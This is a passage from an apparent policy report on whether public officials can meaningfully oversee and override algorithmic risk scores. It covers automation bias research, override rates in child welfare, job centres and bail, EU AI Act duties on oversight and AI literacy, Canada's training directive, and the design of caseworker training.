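On average, AI helped people, but people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at telling when to ignore it. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. People identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone reached 55% and the AI 73%, while together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone.

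Neither explanations nor information about the AI's confidence made a significant difference to these results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to both and more to how tasks are divided between people and AI. They found only three experiments that assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. In those experiments, the combination did better than either alone, but the difference was far from significant.

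The result on explanations averages over very different tasks, so explanations could still help in some settings and harm in others. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between experiments were large and that much of the variation remains unexplained. They also relied partly on comparing separate experiments, which differed in more than whether participants saw an explanation. The result is decent evidence against expecting explanations to help in general, but it doesn't show that a particular explanation is useless to a particular caseworker.

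A benefits agency might also want to compare caseworkers with AI to caseworkers without it, since those are its realistic options if the law requires a person to decide. The average result for that comparison was clearly positive. But officials can be more accurate on average with AI and still miss most of its errors, so the result would be little comfort to a claimant who was wrongly flagged.

### Errors that an explanation can reveal

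Explanations have sometimes helped people to spot a faulty system. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), deliberately trained a bad image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 students with some training in machine learning, 10 trusted it at first, but only 3 did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The students could recognise the mistake immediately because they knew that snow is not part of a wolf.

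By contrast, in an experiment by Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) on advice for people with diabetes, explanations persuaded participants to follow the advice even when it was incorrect, and did not improve their performance. Laypeople who don't know the right insulin dose have nothing to check the explanation against.

An explanation is therefore most likely to expose a wrong recommendation if it contains something the official can check with knowledge or documents they already have. If it includes a wrongly recorded address, for example, the caseworker can compare the address with the documents in the file. In the police experiment, the explanation that robbers often flee by the highway matched what officers already believed and gave them nothing to look up. The recruiters could see the gender grades but needed a rule for what to do about them.

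Even under good conditions, explanations can reveal only some errors. Suppose the benefits office gives caseworkers a faithful explanation of each of its 600 flags, 420 of which are wrong. For 42 of the wrong flags, the explanation points to a false entry, and the caseworkers catch all 42. For the other 378, the explanation cites true facts. The claimant did move and file late, but is still entitled to the full benefit. Removing the 42 leaves 558 flags, of which 180 are right, so the share of correct flags rises from 30% to 32%.

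A caseworker would not help those 378 claimants by reading the reasons for the flag more carefully. The caseworker has to investigate the claim itself, and a convincing explanation might even discourage that. The premise that an official with an explanation will spot a wrong recommendation holds when the data contain errors or the model relies on something obviously irrelevant, if the official has the time and authority to act. It fails for the ordinary wrong flag, where the resemblance the system detected is real but means nothing in this case.

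### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most participants in these experiments met a system for the first time and used it for a few minutes. Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias mainly occurs in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems, such as aviation. The officers in their study had at most three recommendations to get used to the system. A caseworker who has used a tool for three years may rely on it much more, especially if it is nearly always right. A caseworker who has spent as long with a fraud model whose flags are wrong 70% of the time could start dismissing flags without reading them.

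The tasks also leave out many of the conditions officials work under. Police officers often decide in teams and under pressure. Benefits caseworkers have targets, colleagues to ask and files that may run to dozens of pages, and they may have to defend their decisions to a manager or a court. Some of these conditions should increase over-reliance and others should reduce it, so the experiments don't show whether officials would over-rely more or less than the participants did. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks researchers choose may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. Field studies of how often officials override recommendations cover real conditions, but they usually lack a comparison group that worked without the system.

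Experiments that score accuracy need an answer key, which exists for tasks such as identifying birds or doing sums. In casework the closest equivalent is often the outcome of an appeal, but most claimants never file one. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a court judgment has no independent answer key, because it can only be assessed through another legal procedure. A bail experiment can compare a prediction with what a released defendant went on to do, but it can't check whether a judge was right to detain someone who might never have reoffended.

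## The power to override, and how officials use it

Participants in most of the laboratory experiments could ignore the machine's advice with little consequence, but a caseworker who departs from a recommendation may need a supervisor's signature, have to write down reasons, or take the blame if the decision turns out badly.

### What the AI Act requires

On an ordinary reading, Article 14(4)(d) gives overseers four different powers. A caseworker can decide not to use the system and assess the claim without it. They can disregard a flag, which means seeing it but giving it no weight. They can override a recommendation by deciding against it, or reverse an output that has already taken effect, for example by restoring a payment that the software stopped overnight. A provider would struggle to defend a screen that doesn't let caseworkers close a file without picking one of the model's proposed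 outcomes.

The provider can build an override function, but only the public authority using the system can ensure that officials can use it without repercussions. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must choose overseers who are competent, trained and authorised to do the job, and who have "the necessary support". The AI Act doesn't define authority, and Article 26(3) lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. An office may therefore require a second signature for some overrides, but if it refuses nearly all of them, its caseworkers don't have the authority that Article 26(2) requires. Assigning oversight to the supervisor who gives the second signature would not solve this if the supervisor sees only a score and a caseworker's two-line request.

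### What an override costs the official

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. The county flags a report if any child's score for risk of removal from home is 18 or higher. A call worker can close a flagged report without an investigation only if a supervisor approves. Investigating a report with a low score requires no such approval, so workers can override a low score more easily than a high one.

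Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, describes how Swedish job centres in 2022 made some overrides harder than others. An algorithm recommended that each jobseeker look for work independently, get job-search assistance from a private firm, or receive more intensive support. Caseworkers had to record a reason for rejecting a recommendation of job-search assistance, and they needed a committee's approval to give this assistance when the algorithm had not recommended it. Otherwise they were free to decide.

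The British Home Office has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's information regulator, that IPIC applies "business rules" to records and recommends which immigration action staff should consider next, so they spend less time searching for cases. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* draws on internal documents the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. Training materials mention recommendations about deportation, bail conditions and the scheme under which EU citizens can stay in Britain.

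According to Privacy International, an official who rejects an IPIC recommendation has to explain why, while one who accepts it does not. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group concludes that the design pushes officials towards accepting. This is a reasonable inference, but it is not evidence of what officials did, and the group gives no figures on how often they reject recommendations. The regulator received Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* in August 2025. *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group by Chiusi (2026), still listed IPIC in October 2026 among the tools that the Home Office was trialling or using.

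Suppose caseworkers in the hypothetical benefits office need ten minutes to write reasons for dismissing a flag and no time to justify accepting one. Dismissing all 420 wrong flags would take them 70 hours. A team with a backlog could save most of that time by agreeing with the model.

Asking officials to explain overrides still helps an office find out where its model fails, and it can expose an official who dismisses flags out of prejudice. An office could keep these benefits without favouring acceptance by asking for a short reason whether the official accepts or overrides the recommendation.

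### Protection from reprisals

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, already protects some overseers. It covers companies that organise work through apps, such as food delivery platforms. These companies must have enough staff to oversee automated decisions about their workers, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the decisions. The directive also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

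Article 26(2) of the AI Act contains no such protection. One could argue that "necessary support" includes it, but that would be a broad reading of the phrase. The Act does apply the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of it. Those rules could help a caseworker who reports that the office forbids overrides, but not one who gets a poor appraisal for dismissing too many flags.

National employment or civil service law may also protect officials, and judges have judicial independence. These general rules work best against dismissal. It is much harder to prove that a manager withheld a promotion because someone overrode the AI's recommendations. EU law on AI gives clearer protection to a person who reviews the suspension of couriers' accounts than to one who reviews the suspension of benefits.

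### What an override rate hides

An authority that wants to show that its officials think for themselves may publish how often they override the system. Suppose caseworkers in the benefits office dismiss 252 of the 420 wrong flags and 36 of the 180 right ones. They have overridden the system in 288 of 600 cases, or 48%. The table compares them with two other groups that have the same override rate.

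| How caseworkers choose which flags to dismiss | Wrong flags dismissed | Right flags dismissed | Flags remaining | Share of remaining flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By checking the file | 252 | 36 | 312 | 46% |
| At random | 202 | 86 | 312 | 30% |
| By following a mistaken hunch | 180 | 108 | 312 | 23% |

Dismissing flags at random leaves the share of correct flags at 30%, and dismissing them on the mistaken hunch lowers it. As with the agreement rates compared earlier, a reader can't tell from the 48% alone which group works in the office.

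Even the careful caseworkers' overrides reduce the number of irregular claims found, from 180 to 144, but 252 people whose claims are in order are spared further trouble. That is seven people spared for each irregular claim missed, which many would consider a good trade-off in a benefits office but not in child protection.

An override rate is more informative if the office also knows how often the model is wrong. If 420 of 600 flags were wrong and caseworkers dismissed only 1% of the 600, they would have dismissed six flags and missed at least 414 wrong ones.

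From 2014 until 2019, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The group suggested that staff lacked time, feared their superiors' reaction or believed the computer was objective. A short questionnaire can hardly have been right 99% of the time, so the low rate suggests that staff deferred to it. The rate does not prove this, because nobody had established how often the profiles were wrong. Poland's constitutional court ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government abolished it the following year.

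An office has to investigate some of the files its staff dismissed to learn how many had been flagged correctly. Researchers who study overrides in real offices face the same problem and have had to find other ways to tell good overrides from bad ones.

### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

After Allegheny County introduced its tool in August 2016, a technical fault sometimes caused database queries to wrongly return zeros, for example for a family's earlier contact with child welfare services. Workers therefore saw some scores that differed from what the model should have produced, although most were correct or close. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared decisions on 11,802 reports with both the displayed score and the corrected one.

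The workers' decisions matched the corrected scores, which they had never seen, better than the displayed ones. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. These extra investigations seem to have been justified. When workers investigated a report whose score was too low, the family later received services in more than half of cases, compared with 15% for the other reports in that range.

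The evidence on scores that were too high is less encouraging, because most families flagged by mistake still faced an investigation. Workers investigated 57% of the mistakenly flagged reports, compared with 66% of all flagged reports. They were therefore somewhat better than chance at rejecting mistaken flags, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to reject one.

The same researchers' 2022 follow-up, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared wrongly flagged reports with unflagged ones that had similar corrected scores. Workers appeared to investigate the wrongly flagged reports more often, and these investigations appeared less likely to lead to help for the family. This hints at automation bias in cases where an override needed approval, but there were only 41 wrongly flagged reports, so the result is not statistically reliable.

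The fault did not affect reports at random, which makes the good results harder to interpret. Reports with scores that were too low may also have sounded more alarming on the phone. The workers could then have made the right decision because of the call, without suspecting that the score was wrong. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) confirms that the workers did not know about the fault, which lasted until February 2019. Good decisions on individual reports can thus protect families while the system keeps producing wrong scores.

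Working conditions probably helped. The workers heard the callers' accounts and could open the original records, which contained the correct information. Many had also learned the job before the county introduced the tool. They received no explanation of the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged workers from looking at the records.

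Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that veterans, who had worked without the tool, were better than newer workers at compensating for the fault, even though newer workers' decisions followed the score more closely. Veterans investigated more reports at every score. The data covered 76 call workers, including temporary staff.

The workers also prevented the tool from widening the racial gap in investigations. According to the 2022 follow-up, if the score alone had picked the same number of reports, the county would have investigated 66% of those involving Black children and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 points. With workers deciding, it investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of nine points, the same as before the tool arrived. The figures do not show which of those investigations were necessary.

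Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed Allegheny workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). They found that the workers' reliance on the score depended partly on pressure and incentives within the organisation, as well as on what the workers knew about the family and believed about the tool.

### Caseworkers who explained the score away

In Douglas County, Colorado, child welfare workers decide in small teams which reports to investigate. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 team meetings about 207 reports, recorded soon after the county introduced a risk score. The county randomly assigned teams to see the score or work without it. Teams with access read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached a view before opening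 the score. They were then supposed to take the score into account in their final decision.

A high score changed the decision in only two of the 207 reports, though not all of the teams could see a score. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions. Caseworkers welcomed scores that agreed with them and never questioned those scores. They found mid-range scores useless, and one said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me."

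When a score contradicted their view, caseworkers usually looked for a fault in the tool. Some objections were sound. The score used only historical data, so it could not reflect an injury or a recent divorce described in the new report. In one case, a team closed a report with a score of 19 because child protection staff had already investigated the family's earlier problems. Other objections came from misunderstanding the tool. Caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the model did not use them, and some admitted they had not read the training materials.

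These caseworkers were clearly not deferring to the tool, but the study can't show whether they were right to ignore it. If they were right, the county gained almost nothing from the tool, but if they were wrong, some children may have gone without an investigation they needed. Asking teams to form a view before they see the score protects their independence, but it also gives them a position to defend.

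The teams also faced some pressure. In one meeting, caseworkers who had decided to close a report worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision "because of the score". Both decisions that changed went from closing the report to having someone look into it.

### When overrides make decisions worse

Rambjer's study of Swedish job centres is larger and less favourable to human judgment. It covers 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Jobseekers booked a time slot without knowing whom they would meet, so caseworkers saw broadly similar groups of people. Rambjer could therefore compare the results of caseworkers who often departed from the algorithm with those of caseworkers who rarely did.

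On average, caseworkers departed from the recommendation in 13.5% of cases, but the rate differed greatly depending on what was recommended. When the algorithm recommended that somebody search independently, caseworkers put the person in a programme 9.3% of the time. When it recommended a programme, the person ended up searching independently 53.7% of the time. Some of the latter cases may have been delays, since Rambjer generally counted people as searching independently if they had not started a programme within three months.

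The agency wanted to reserve programmes for people who were unlikely to find work alone. Among those whom caseworkers left to search independently, the share who found full-time work within six months was 1.3 percentage points lower than if the same number had been chosen by the algorithm's ranking. Only 20% of caseworkers chose better than the algorithm. Overrides also seem to have reduced employment overall. Compared with no overrides, the average override rate was associated with 1.4 percentage points less full-time employment after six months. The difference after twelve months was smaller and not statistically significant.

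The agency estimated that the algorithm was only 68% accurate, compared with 57% for random classification. It updated the algorithm in April 2023. Caseworkers saw only the recommended category, so they could not tell a borderline case from a clear one.

The reasons caseworkers had to write down for overriding the algorithm are more revealing than the override rate. The table covers people whom the algorithm recommended for job-search assistance but whom the caseworker left to search independently. It compares their employment rate with Rambjer's estimated average for all jobseekers searching independently.

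| Recorded reason | People | Difference in employment rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Already working or about to start a job | 1,164 | +23.5 |
| Caseworker judged the chance of finding work to be high | 502 | +6.8 |
| Already getting help from an employer-funded organisation | 295 | −16.5 |
| Ineligible because of a seat on a company board | 448 | −17.5 |
| Jobseeker declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 |

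Caseworkers who predicted that somebody would find work were right more often than chance, though only 47 of them gave this reason. The worst results came when they gave in to people who didn't want the programme. Caseworkers could have insisted, and Rambjer suggests that respecting jobseekers' wishes may be one way overrides reduce employment. The figures for company board members are different because those overrides applied an eligibility rule rather than a prediction. A single override rate would combine all these decisions.

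Overrides also changed who got help. The algorithm recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden. Rambjer thinks this gap was larger than the groups' job prospects justified. Caseworkers placed 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of people born in Sweden in programmes. This made access more equal, but overrides were associated with lower employment among people born in Sweden and had no clear effect among immigrants.

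Studies of American judges point in a similar direction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, whose method Rambjer borrowed, found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, while the other 10% did better. In Kentucky, according to a 2019 study by Albright that Cheng and Chouldechova summarise, judges more often overrode a recommendation against cash bail when a moderate-risk defendant was Black. The recommendation was the same for both groups, and the overrides made the outcomes less equal.

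Judges may also catch errors in one direction only. The follow-up to the Allegheny study cites research on Maryland, where people sometimes miscalculated recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but for violent offences they became more lenient when the recommendation was mistakenly too low. The equivalent in a benefits office would be caseworkers catching wrong flags but missing irregular claims that the model failed to flag.

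### Whether human oversight legitimises flawed tools

Ben Green, who co-wrote the bail experiment described earlier, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green argues that such policies can do harm. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments use algorithms that make serious mistakes and can discriminate.
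2. Policies respond by requiring a person to oversee the algorithm or make the final decision.
3. This protects people only if the overseer can recognise bad outputs and correct them.
4. Research suggests that people can't do this reliably.
5. Oversight requirements therefore fail to provide the protection they promise.
6. They nevertheless make the algorithms look safe, so agencies can adopt tools that the public might otherwise reject, and can blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

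The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which the field evidence only partly supports. The Swedish caseworkers and most of the bail judges made worse predictions than the algorithms they overrode. Allegheny's workers, however, compensated for many scores that were too low, and some of those decisions probably protected children. They had the original records, experience and around half an hour for each call. Green could reply that few agencies offer such conditions, and that even in Allegheny, 57% of the wrongly flagged reports led to an investigation. The evidence that overseers catch some errors supports letting them override a tool, but it is a weak argument for adopting a bad one.

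The sixth premise is harder to test, because nobody can observe what an agency would have done without an oversight policy. The premise fits the American and British rules described earlier, under which a person's involvement can reduce an authority's other duties. This objection applies less to the AI Act, because human review does not change a system's classification.

### Who takes the blame

Green's worry about blame builds on Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, an operator with little control over the system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

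A benefits caseworker could end up in the same position. If the caseworker accepts an incorrect flag and cuts a benefit, the authority can point out that the caseworker could have dismissed it. If the caseworker dismisses a correct flag, the file contains a warning that the caseworker didn't act on. The second mistake is probably easier to turn into a disciplinary case, especially when a child has come to harm.

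Audits can affect how officials use their power to override. In the benefits office, the careful caseworkers dismissed 36 correct flags and accepted 168 wrong ones. An audit that looked only at dismissed flags would find only the 36 mistakes. Caseworkers would soon learn that accepting a flag is safer for them, whatever it means for the claimant. Sampling both accepted and dismissed flags would avoid this incentive.

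The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, so a market surveillance authority would not fine a caseworker for a badly designed system. But the Act does not prevent an employer from disciplining the caseworker. An employer that wants its staff to use their judgment would have to promise, preferably in writing, that an override made for honest and recorded reasons is not misconduct, even if it proves wrong.

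### Green's institutional alternative

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would review this justification and approve or reject the tool before the agency could use it. Officials would no longer have to make up for a tool the agency should not be using, and algorithms would still not decide alone.

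The benefits office could produce some of this evidence fairly cheaply. Before launch, it could give caseworkers a few hundred old claims, some flagged correctly and some incorrectly, whose correct outcomes it has established independently. If they dismissed about 60% of the wrong flags and 20% of the right ones, as the careful caseworkers did, the office would know how many errors their review corrects and how many it introduces. If they dismissed both kinds at the same rate, their review would not be improving on the model. The test should use normal workloads and the real approval rules, since both affect how readily people override.

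The AI Act requires effective oversight, but it does not require an authority to run such a test on its own staff or ask the public for approval. Amsterdam came closer to Green's approach when it ran a live pilot of its welfare model and scrapped the model as a result.

Public approval has its own weaknesses. A small municipality may lack the staff to gather the evidence, and elected representatives may approve a harsh fraud model because it is popular. Approval would also come too early to help a claimant who was flagged because of a correction that the office later reversed. That claimant still depends on a caseworker who has the authority to dismiss the flag and knows enough about the system to see why they should.

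## What training officials need, and what it achieves

Caseworkers need training on a system to know enough to dismiss its flags. The AI Act has required employers to provide some of this training since February 2025, but the July 2026 amendment loosened the requirement.

### Article 4 before and after the amendment

Article 4 of the AI Act concerns AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI in an informed way and recognise its opportunities, risks and possible harm. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, compares the old and new wording. Providers and deployers previously had to do their best to ensure that people operating and using AI for them had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need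 not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

The old wording only required employers to do their best, but it let an inspector ask whether the staff knew enough. Today an authority whose caseworkers have learned very little can still comply if it took reasonable measures. Those measures must reflect what the staff already know, the context in which they use the system and the people they use it on. A benefits agency whose only training for caseworkers was a course on writing chatbot prompts would struggle to show that it had considered the context in which they use fraud scores.

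The Act does not require a standard course, certificate or AI officer, according to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The regulator still advises organisations to keep records of their training, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. The European Commission explains that national market surveillance authorities enforce Article 4.

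The Act makes a stricter demand for the people who oversee high-risk systems.

| | General duty (Article 4) | Overseers (Article 26(2)) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must learn | Everyone who operates or uses AI for the organisation | The people to whom the deployer assigns oversight |
| Which systems | Any AI system | High-risk systems |
| What the deployer owes | Measures that support learning | Overseers who actually have the necessary competence and training |
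| When it applies | Since 2 February 2025, in its present form since 27 July 2026 | From 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2030 for many existing public-sector systems |

Only the general duty applies now. Until 2030, an agency that keeps its old fraud model unchanged may owe the caseworkers who use it nothing more under the Act. A summary tool that the provider has exempted as minor will remain subject only to the general duty.

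The policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Interface, 2026) proposes three tiers of training that would cover both duties. All staff would get general awareness training, and those who need an AI system for their job would learn its limits and how to verify its output. Overseers of high-risk systems would also learn how to recognise malfunctions and bias, and when to override the system. The employer would assess their competence at least once a year. The brief has no legal force, but an authority that followed it would be well prepared for 2027.

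Data protection law already gives authorities some reason to train officials. The EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for the EU institutions, advises in a checklist that training should support human oversight of automated decisions, with more formal arrangements where the risk is high. Under Dutch guidance from July 2025, as summarised by the digital regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, people who review automated decisions should have AI literacy, training, a manageable workload and real authority to override. An authority that does not train its caseworkers therefore weakens its argument that a person, not the software, made the decision.

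### Canada's training requirements

Canada's training requirement is specific to each system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in the version that applied from April 2023, required departments to train employees in a system's design, function and implementation, so that they could "review, explain and oversee its operations". In the US, memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to train staff who use high-impact AI.

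According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to any score, summary or recommendation that an officer sees while deciding a case, even if the officer makes the final decision. It also covers hand-written rules that replace human judgment. It would probably have covered the Dutch student grant agency's risk profile.

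How much training a department must provide depends on the system's impact level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets that level with a questionnaire of 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The risk questions carry up to 169 points, and the share a system receives determines its level.

| Impact level | Share of risk points | Training under the 2023 version |
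|---|---|---|
| I (little or none) | 0–25% | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | Documentation on the system's design and functionality |
| III (high) | 51–75% | Documentation and completed training courses |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify that staff completed them |

At Levels III and IV a person also had to make the final decision, so courses were compulsory wherever the human decision was.

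Under this scoring, good safeguards elsewhere could reduce the training staff must receive, even though the staff are meant to be a safeguard themselves. Suppose a fraud model gets 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns at least 60 of the 75 points for reducing risk, the tool takes 15% off the risk score, which lowers it to 76.5 points, or 45%, and moves the model to Level II. Under the 2023 rules, the staff would then have had to receive a document but not complete a course.

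The Government of Canada's November 2024 proposal, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, would have removed this gap. It extended training to every employee who develops, uses or manages a system or makes decisions relating to it, and required training suited to their role even at Level I. At Level III, it added the technical side of the system and made the training recurring. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The adopted text differs from the proposal in places, so the proposal shows the direction of the change but not the exact requirements at each level today. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring among the main improvements, and does not mention training.

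### What a caseworker has to learn

A training syllabus can be drawn fairly directly from what a caseworker does with a flagged file, although neither the AI Act nor the Canadian directive contains one. The examples below use the hypothetical benefits office's figures and, for explanations, its small points table.

| Task | What the caseworker must know | How a trainer could test it |
|---|---|---|
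| Opening a flagged file | A flag means that the claim resembles past claims in which staff found an irregularity | Explain a flag to a colleague without using the word "fraud" |
| Deciding how much weight to give it | 30% of flags are right, and 120 irregular claims got no flag | Estimate the chance that a flagged claim is irregular |
| Handling a weak group | Only 20% of flags on self-employed people are right, against 35% for everyone else | Give separate estimates for two claimants |
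| Reading an explanation | Removing an entry can lower the score by more than the points credited to it | Predict the score of the 27% claim without the address change (15%, not 20%) |
| Spotting data errors | Which records the model uses, from what date, and what it can't read | Find a reversed correction planted in a practice file |
| Overriding | When the office expects it, who must approve it and what to write down | Dismiss a wrong flag in a practice copy of the system |

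The Bundesnetzagentur suggests building up knowledge in three stages, from basic terms and the history of AI, through the technical aspects of the system in use, to training for a particular role. Almost everything in the table belongs to the second and third stages, so an agency with only one day for training should probably start with those. The one essential fact about machine learning for a caseworker is that the model learned from colleagues' earlier decisions, including any that were too harsh.

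For the last task, caseworkers need a rule from the office as well as training. Without a rule, they may be as unsure what to do as the recruiters who could see that a system penalised women. A workable rule for the benefits office might be to dismiss a flag once the file explains the entries that triggered it and nothing else in the claim needs explaining. If the system gives no reasons, the caseworker would have to check every entry the model uses.

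Caseworkers also need to stay good at ordinary casework, because only someone who knows benefits law can tell whether a change of address affects entitlement. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Public Services* (2026) examines two cases in which public bodies introduced algorithmic tools, and finds that the tools eroded critical competence among staff and gave many citizens bad experiences. Having caseworkers decide some claims without seeing the flag would keep their skills in use and show the office what they decide on their own.

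### What a flag alone should make you believe

A trainer can teach the second task with one question: if all you know about a claim is that the model flagged it, how likely is it to be irregular?

The answer is 30%, and a wrong answer usually shows which mistake the person made. Someone who says 95% has used the model's accuracy across all 10,000 claims. Someone who says 60% has used the share of irregular claims that the model flags instead of the share of flagged claims that are irregular. Someone who says 3% has ignored the flag.

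The answer is so low because irregular claims are rare. Before any flag, there are 3 irregular claims for every 97 in order. The model flags 60% of the irregular claims and about 4.3% of the others, so a flag is roughly 14 times as likely on an irregular claim. Multiplying the 3 by 14 gives 42 irregular claims for every 97 in order, so about 30% of flagged claims are irregular. The flag is strong evidence, but a flagged claim is still more likely to be in order.

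The trainer can then add a fact that the model could not have used, such as a letter explaining the claimant's circumstances. Suppose that 210 of the 420 wrongly flagged claims and 18 of the 180 irregular ones have such a letter on file. With a letter, the chance of an irregularity falls to 18 in 228, or 8%. Without one, it rises to 162 in 372, or 44%, which is still less than half.

The last part of the exercise tests whether the caseworker counts the same evidence twice. The caseworker learns that the claimant moved house recently and has to say whether the estimate should go up again. The move alone shouldn't raise it, because the model uses address history and the flag already reflects the move. Caseworkers are likely to make this mistake in practice, since the facts they notice in a file are often the ones that raised the score.

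### Warnings and practice

It is much less clear that training of this kind makes officials decide better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says one possible remedy for automation bias is for people to have accurate expectations of how a system performs. It also says the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions. Training doesn't change any of these, so even good training may have a limited effect.

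Warnings are the form of training that takes the least effort, and the results are discouraging. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that tracks human trust in a system step by step and compares it with how much trust the system deserves. At 26 steps where trust was too high, a fixed warning alone left it unchanged at 21. When a prompt was added to the warning, trust changed at 19 of 21 steps, rising at 14 and falling at only 5. Some of those rises may have been improvements, because the count includes steps where trust had been too low. The numbers of steps are small, and they measure trust, not the quality of decisions.

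Practising on recommendations that the trainer knows to be wrong seems more promising, but a caseworker who practised on ten wrong flags in a row might learn to dismiss flags. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites a study in which conspicuous errors caused a sharp loss of trust that later corrections only partly repaired. The practice files should therefore contain right and wrong flags in about the proportion that the office sees, three to seven, and the trainer should reveal the true outcome after each one.

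Feedback on real cases is more useful if the office pools everyone's results, because one caseworker sees too few flags to notice patterns. For example, flags on self-employed claimants might be wrong more often than others. Experience without feedback may not help much. Allegheny's veteran call workers did not appear to compensate for the faulty scores any better than newer colleagues did.

### Expertise and AI literacy courses

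*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with a similar sample of the general public, and found that the cadets had more realistic views of AI and were less prone to automation bias. The paper concludes that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce this bias, but the comparison can't establish this, because West Point selects its cadets as well as training them. The paper also finds that reducing automation bias does not necessarily reduce algorithm aversion, so a course may have to address them separately.

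*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on the same tutoring decisions and found that professional knowledge gave a modest advantage. When the AI offered a wrong label, the tutors got 66% of the questions wrong and the others got 75.5% wrong, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation. The gap was not statistically significant when the AI gave only written reasoning. If caseworkers are similar, their expertise may protect them least against the fluent rationales that language models now produce.

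Courses in AI literacy raise AI literacy scores. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who played the role of a language model in training averaged 55.2 on a literacy scale, compared with 51.4 in the control group. The largest gain was in understanding data. The two groups did not differ significantly in recognising when an AI is trying to persuade them, a skill closer to what an official needs when given a plausible but wrong recommendation.

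Governments mostly report how many people sign up for or complete a course. Interface notes that Elements of AI, a free Finnish course, has attracted more than two million enrolments, and that the UK aims to train 10 million workers by 2030, with a digital badge for those who finish its courses. These figures don't measure how people treat a recommendation after the training. Confidence is no better as a measure, since bankers and recruiters have felt sure of choices that were no better than chance.

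None of these studies trained public officials and then measured whether they decided cases better. The available measures are also weak. Interface cites a 2024 review which found that the validated tests of AI literacy were for students and the general public, and that researchers had seldom checked more than their basic validity. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that many experiments ask people how much they trust a system overall, when they should measure whether that trust matches what the system can do. The experiments also use such different methods that their results are hard to compare.

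### A trial that an agency could run

Rather than wait for better research, a large benefits agency could extend the pre-launch test described earlier. It would give two groups of caseworkers the same past claims and choose at random which group takes the course first.

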